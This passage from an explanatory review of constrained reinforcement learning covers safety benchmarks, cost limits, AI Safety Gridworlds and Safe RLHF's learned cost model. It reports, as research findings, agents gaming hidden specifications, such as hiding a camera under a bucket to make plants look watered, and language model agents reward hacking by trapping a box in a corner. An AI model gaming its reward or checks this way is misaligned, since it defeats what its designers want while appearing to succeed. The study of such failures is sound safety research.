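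9. Decide before testing which checkpoint counts and which cost limit to train with, then test on new episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the racing task was 20.9 or 41.4, depending on how many rounds of training the average covered.

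## What a low cost score does not show

Enough training runs can establish that a method's average cost is below 25, but on some tasks this is no achievement because an algorithm that ignores cost also meets the limit. In CRAX, plain PPO had an average cost of 20.2 on the first level of Humanoid Height, where the robot walks under a ceiling. On Walker Pathway, where the robot steps between hazards, its average cost was 15.0 on the first level and 21.8 on the second. All seven cost-aware methods also passed these three tasks. Sauté benefits most, because they are three of the six tasks it passed. Without them, its safe percentage falls from 25% to 14%.

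PPO's cost is only a rough guide to whether a limit is slack, because PPO may not find the best unconstrained policy. Tomilin and colleagues also trained unconstrained SAC on the first level of Humanoid Height, and it exceeded the limit. They made the first level lenient so that most existing methods could learn something there. At the third level, PPO exceeds the limit on all eight tasks.

When a policy can maximize return without exceeding the cost limit, a constrained method should do as well as an unconstrained one, so a lower return can reveal a fault in the method. On the first level of Humanoid Height in CRAX, no method's average cost exceeded the limit at any point in training, yet PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2,793, compared with 5,230 for PPO. Early falls may explain part of the gap. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, and CRAX updates it by comparing cost per step with the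 limit of 25 divided by the full episode length, which is 0.025 for this task. A humanoid that falls after 400 steps at a total cost of 15 averages 0.0375 per step, so the multiplier could rise even though the episode was within the limit.

### Low cost from doing little

In DoggoButton1, a four-legged robot has to press buttons among hazards and moving gremlins. PPO's average cost on this task was 189. Six of the eight constrained methods in *Safety-Gymnasium* met the limit of 25, with costs from about 1 to 11, but none of the six reached more than 2% of PPO's return. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian's lowest cost on any task was 1.4, for a six-legged spider whose return was 0.0.

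Driving policies show a milder form of the problem. On the harder racing level in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, no policy completed a single stage of the route, and lower costs largely reflected shorter distances. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, the paper's method reduced the share of very high-cost episodes, but 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from cars that barely drove, although the average return also rose, from −653 to −468.

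Benchmark tables list return next to cost, so an attentive reader will notice a robot that stands still. A robot that earns 30% of PPO's return is harder to judge. It can be compared with a policy that needs no safety training and chooses at random before each episode, with fixed probabilities, whether to run PPO or stand still. If standing still gives zero cost and zero return, and PPO has an average cost of 45, then running PPO in about 55% of episodes gives about 55% of its return at an average cost of 25. The table applies this comparison to the published *Safety-Gymnasium* scores.

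| Task | PPO's cost | Return of the coin toss (share of PPO's) | Best return within the limit, of eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntGoal1 | 45 | 55% | 29% |
| DoggoPush1 | 33 | 76% | 53% |
| PointButton1 | 152 | 17% | 0% |
| CarGoal1 | 60 | 42% | 55% |
| PointGoal1 | 48 | 52% | 72% |
| RacecarGoal1 | 107 | 23% | 119% |

On nine of the 20 navigation tasks, including all five Button tasks, no constrained method within the limit did as well as the coin toss. On the other eleven, at least one did. The estimate for the coin toss is a little generous on the Button tasks, because a gremlin could run into a parked robot. The coin toss is also unsuitable for deployment, since it meets an average limit while letting some episodes have far too high a cost. But by the CMDP's criterion, a method that does worse than the coin toss has not learned a worthwhile way of doing the task safely.

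### The limit and the unit of cost

A policy that meets a cost limit of 25 may exceed a limit of 15, and the benchmark does not determine which limit is right. To show how far requirements can differ, Tomilin and colleagues contrast a self-driving car, which cannot be perfectly safe among unpredictable pedestrians, with a nuclear reactor's controller, which has no margin for error.

In their runs at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to each limit, but the return it lost at the strictest one is hard to interpret. They report that tighter limits reduced return on every task. On all three levels of Humanoid Height, however, PPO-Lagrangian's cost under the limit of 25 was between 5.5 and 6.4, so those policies already met the limit of 15. Tightening the limit to 15 therefore required no change in behaviour there, and any loss of return was due to the algorithm.

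To choose a limit, a designer has to know how much harm a given cost represents. Suppose one unsafe step in a thousand injures someone. A cost of 25 per episode then means an average of one injury every 40 episodes, which would be intolerable in a warehouse. If an unsafe step only scuffs the paint, a limit of 25 may be stricter than necessary.

A 0-or-1 cost makes this connection harder to draw because it ignores the force of a collision. Touching a pillar for one step at 0.1 metres per second incurs the same cost as hitting it at 2 metres per second, although the faster collision has 400 times the kinetic energy. The graded costs in CRAX only partly solve this, because contact with a solid obstacle still has a constant cost.

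A designer could make cost proportional to impact energy, but then 400 gentle touches would count as much as one crash, which may be wrong too. Safety Gym provides separate cost signals, so a designer could instead set a limit for each type of harm and avoid having to weigh one type against another.

### Familiar layouts and changed conditions

Safety Gym's random layouts test a trained policy on new arrangements of hazards, but Ray and colleagues draw training and test layouts from the same distribution. The number of hazards, the area they occupy and the robot's mechanics stay the same. Although their benchmark does not do so, they point out that users could easily divide the layouts into a training set and a different test set.

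Real conditions change in more ways than this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, mention physical parameters that differ from the simulator's and other drivers who behave in new ways. One response is to train for the worst case within a set $\mathcal F$ of plausible environments. Applied to a cost limit, this means replacing $J_c(\pi)\le d$ with

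$$\max_{U\in\mathcal F} J_c(\pi,U)\le d,$$

where $U$ is one possible version of the environment. A large set makes the policy cautious, and a small one may omit the change that actually occurs. For an arbitrary set, even the corresponding problem with reward alone is NP-hard, so researchers restrict the set's shape.

A direct test is to train a policy under one set of conditions and run it under another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does this in five environments. In its versions of PointGoal and CarGoal, goals and hazards are placed towards the centre of the arena in training and towards the edge in testing. The robot's lidar is also broken, so the robot discovers a hazard only by touching it. In two running tasks, the robot faces speed limits that did not occur in training and has to infer them from the costs it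 incurs.

Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD) trains a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action in recorded histories of other agents learning. On a new task, the Transformer's weights stay fixed, and it adapts using the record of its own earlier episodes. In previous evaluations, it adapted poorly when trained on histories from a constrained algorithm such as PPO-Lagrangian. Its return stayed below zero in every episode of both running tasks, and it rarely reached the goal in CarGoal.

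Kwon and colleagues change the training histories and add a correction at test time. The new histories come from a teacher that explores more when more of its cost budget remains, and then exploits what it has found. The correction, A-Lag, makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely:

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}.$$

Here $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of the next step. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a multiplier of 2 reduces the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%. Like PPO-Lagrangian, A-Lag adjusts the multiplier based on actual cost, but it does so after every test episode and without retraining the network.

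A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but also a lower final return in four of them. As with the driving policies, some of the reduction in cost may reflect less activity. Kwon and colleagues prove that raising the multiplier never raises the predicted cost for a given history. They give no such guarantee for the actual cost, partly because the prediction covers only one step and so leaves out the cost of a turn that leads into a hazard ten steps later.

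### Harms that the cost function omits

These tests do not check whether the cost function itself is correct. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a designer can get the cost function wrong without noticing, just as with a reward function, and Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If the cost function omits an important harm, an agent can satisfy the constraint perfectly and still be dangerous. On this view, constraints move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function without solving it.

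Benchmark cost functions leave out some events. In PointGoal1, for example, the robot can hit the vase at no cost. In the Push task of CRAX, only the robot incurs costs in hazard zones, and the block it pushes can pass through them freely. If the zones represented people, a policy that pushed a heavy block into them would still have a perfect cost score as long as the robot itself avoided them. The designers left these costs out deliberately, to control difficulty or keep the task simple, but an engineer could leave out similar costs by mistake. The Safety-Gymnasium paper also lists human-centred requirements, such as those for human-machine collaboration, among the constraints that its suite does not fully cover.

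Ray and colleagues replied in 2019 that constraints are compatible with learning from people, because methods that learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function in the same way. They also expected separate prohibitions to be easier to learn and easier to carry over to new tasks. Their experiments used only hand-written costs, so they did not test any of these claims.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

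An earlier suite of environments, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), measures the gap that the objection describes. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, with a reward that the agent receives and a *performance function*, hidden from the agent, that captures what the designer wants, including safety. The paper calls a task a specification problem if the reward and performance function differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same. One robustness problem is a lava field whose safe crossing moves by one cell between training and testing.

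In the side-effects world, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. It can reach the goal in five steps by pushing the box down into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or in seven by taking a detour that pushes the box sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for both routes. The table adds an idle agent, which loses 1 point on each of 100 steps.

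| Behaviour | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take the detour | 43 | 43 |
| Do nothing | −100 | −100 |

A reward-maximising agent takes the direct route because nothing it observes penalises trapping the box. The designer of a CMDP could prevent this by adding a cost for it, but only if they anticipated the problem. Leike and colleagues consider writing down every such constraint laborious and brittle, and would prefer agents with a general tendency to avoid irreversible effects.

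The hidden function also scores an idle agent far below one that traps the box, whereas under a cost limit of zero only the idle agent would be feasible. Leike and colleagues accept this because they want a single measure of everything the designer cares about. But that measure fixes an exchange rate between safety and success, which a separate cost limit was meant to avoid.

In another world, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that *looks* watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. A robot could game a cost that depended on its own camera in the same way. The suite's island world is closest to a CMDP, because the agent can read its distance from the water and must keep that distance above zero, even while learning.

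Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to maximise the visible reward well, but they did poorly on the hidden performance functions of the specification problems. This was expected, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for handling these problems. One could object that it is unfair to judge an agent by a function it cannot observe, but Leike and colleagues answer that real systems will face the same situation because designers' specifications are incomplete.

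Language models have general knowledge that might help them guess what the designer wants in these worlds, but the evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one agent averaged a visible reward of 32.3 and a hidden score of 22.8 on the box task. If the original penalties apply (10 for a corner and 5 for a wall), the 9.5-point gap means the box ended in a corner in at least 90% of episodes. The same results include a hidden score of 41.3 in a world with an off switch, close to the 42 that an agent gets by leaving the switch alone.

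*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* studies agents that work out hidden safety goals from experience and minimal warnings of danger. The task descriptions cover the layout and controls but not what makes an action dangerous.

### Safe RLHF: a cost learned from people

Ray and colleagues' proposal to learn costs from people got a substantial test on a language model in 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train such models. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, if someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

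Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked for separate judgements. Their workers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness data trained a *cost model* $C$. For a prompt $x$ with a more harmful response $y_w$ and a less harmful one $y_l$, the cost model minimises the average of

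$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe.

The first term trains the model to give the more harmful response a higher cost. Rankings alone are not enough to set a meaningful cost limit, because adding 10 to every cost would leave the differences between them unchanged. The other two terms use the safety labels to fix the zero point, so that unsafe responses tend to have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. For example, a cost of 2 corresponds to a predicted probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, that the response is unsafe.

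Dai and colleagues would ideally require every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead, and adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training much as PPO-Lagrangian does. A limit on the average is weaker here than in the robot benchmarks because these costs can be negative. Nine very safe responses with a cost of −2 can offset one extremely harmful response with a cost of 18, for an average of zero. They can tighten the limit by requiring an average below zero, but no average determines what share of the responses are harmful.

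#### Results

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the model more helpful, so it was not simply refusing everything. Its Elo rating, a score computed from paired comparisons as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons with the original and 80% of harmlessness comparisons.

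From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the training data, so the constraint is not the only possible cause of the improvement. Comparisons within the first round are more informative about the method. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim at the expense of the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

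Dai and colleagues' data also support the conjecture that prohibitions are easier to specify separately. Workers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The experiment provides less evidence about transfer to new tasks, because the researchers collected new labels and trained a new cost model in every round, and tested only single exchanges.

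### Errors in a learned cost

In a simulator, the cost of an unsafe step is correct by definition. A cost model can be wrong, and its mistakes affect any count of violations that relies on it. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose it is equally accurate on both kinds. If a fraction $p$ of a language model's responses are really harmful, the cost model flags

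$$q=0.8583\,p+0.1417\,(1-p).$$

The cost model flags 52.2% of responses when $p=53.08\%$, which is nearly right. At $p=2.45\%$, it flags 15.9%, more than six times the true share, and 87% of the flagged responses are harmless. As the language model becomes safer, false positives make up a larger share of the count. These numbers are only illustrative because the accuracy figure comes from a different mix of responses. The published 2.45% avoids this problem because it comes from human labels.

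Human labels at the end do not correct errors during training. If the cost model wrongly scores a kind of harmful advice as safe, and the reward model rates that advice as helpful, training makes it more common. In the robot benchmarks, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier follows the simulator's measured cost, but Safe RLHF has no such independent measurement. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, states that the multiplier follows a moving average of the cost model's output. Harmful advice that the cost model scores as safe therefore lowers the multiplier.

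The specification objection therefore still applies, but less strongly. A learned cost can capture harms that nobody could write as a formula. For example, it can distinguish explaining how a poison works from helping someone use it to poison a person. But people still chose the 14 categories, the prompts and the instructions to the workers, and the constraint does not cover a harm that all of these leave out. New human labels can reveal such gaps only if the labellers look for them.

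### Later methods for language models and robots

Several later methods address the weak guarantee that an average provides. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the plain constraint with one that must hold with high probability. A later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to the summary in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). This more directly addresses the problem of very safe responses offsetting harmful ones. Neither change makes the costs more accurate, so a 95% guarantee about the cost model's scores does not carry over to actual harm.

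Other work changes how training or deployment uses the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning stage. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response. A developer could then change the trade-off without retraining, though the result would still depend on the learned cost.

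SafeVLA, a method for robots, applies constrained learning to a policy that turns images and language into actions. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* tries an easier source of safety judgements, an existing model, CLIP, that scores how well an image matches a sentence. The researchers wrote sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and let the average score influence PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, hoping it would warn of collisions before the simulator recorded a cost.

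In the racing task, no CLIP score rose in the 40 steps before a collision, and the added term had a negligible effect on the multiplier. Even if a score had risen, averaging over a whole round of training would have discarded the timing of the warning. A separate CLIP bonus in the reward accompanied the improvement in the hardest MetaDrive setting, but in the easiest setting the share of very costly episodes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. The researchers also had to write different sentences for each environment, so even this general-purpose model did not provide a description of danger that worked across tasks.
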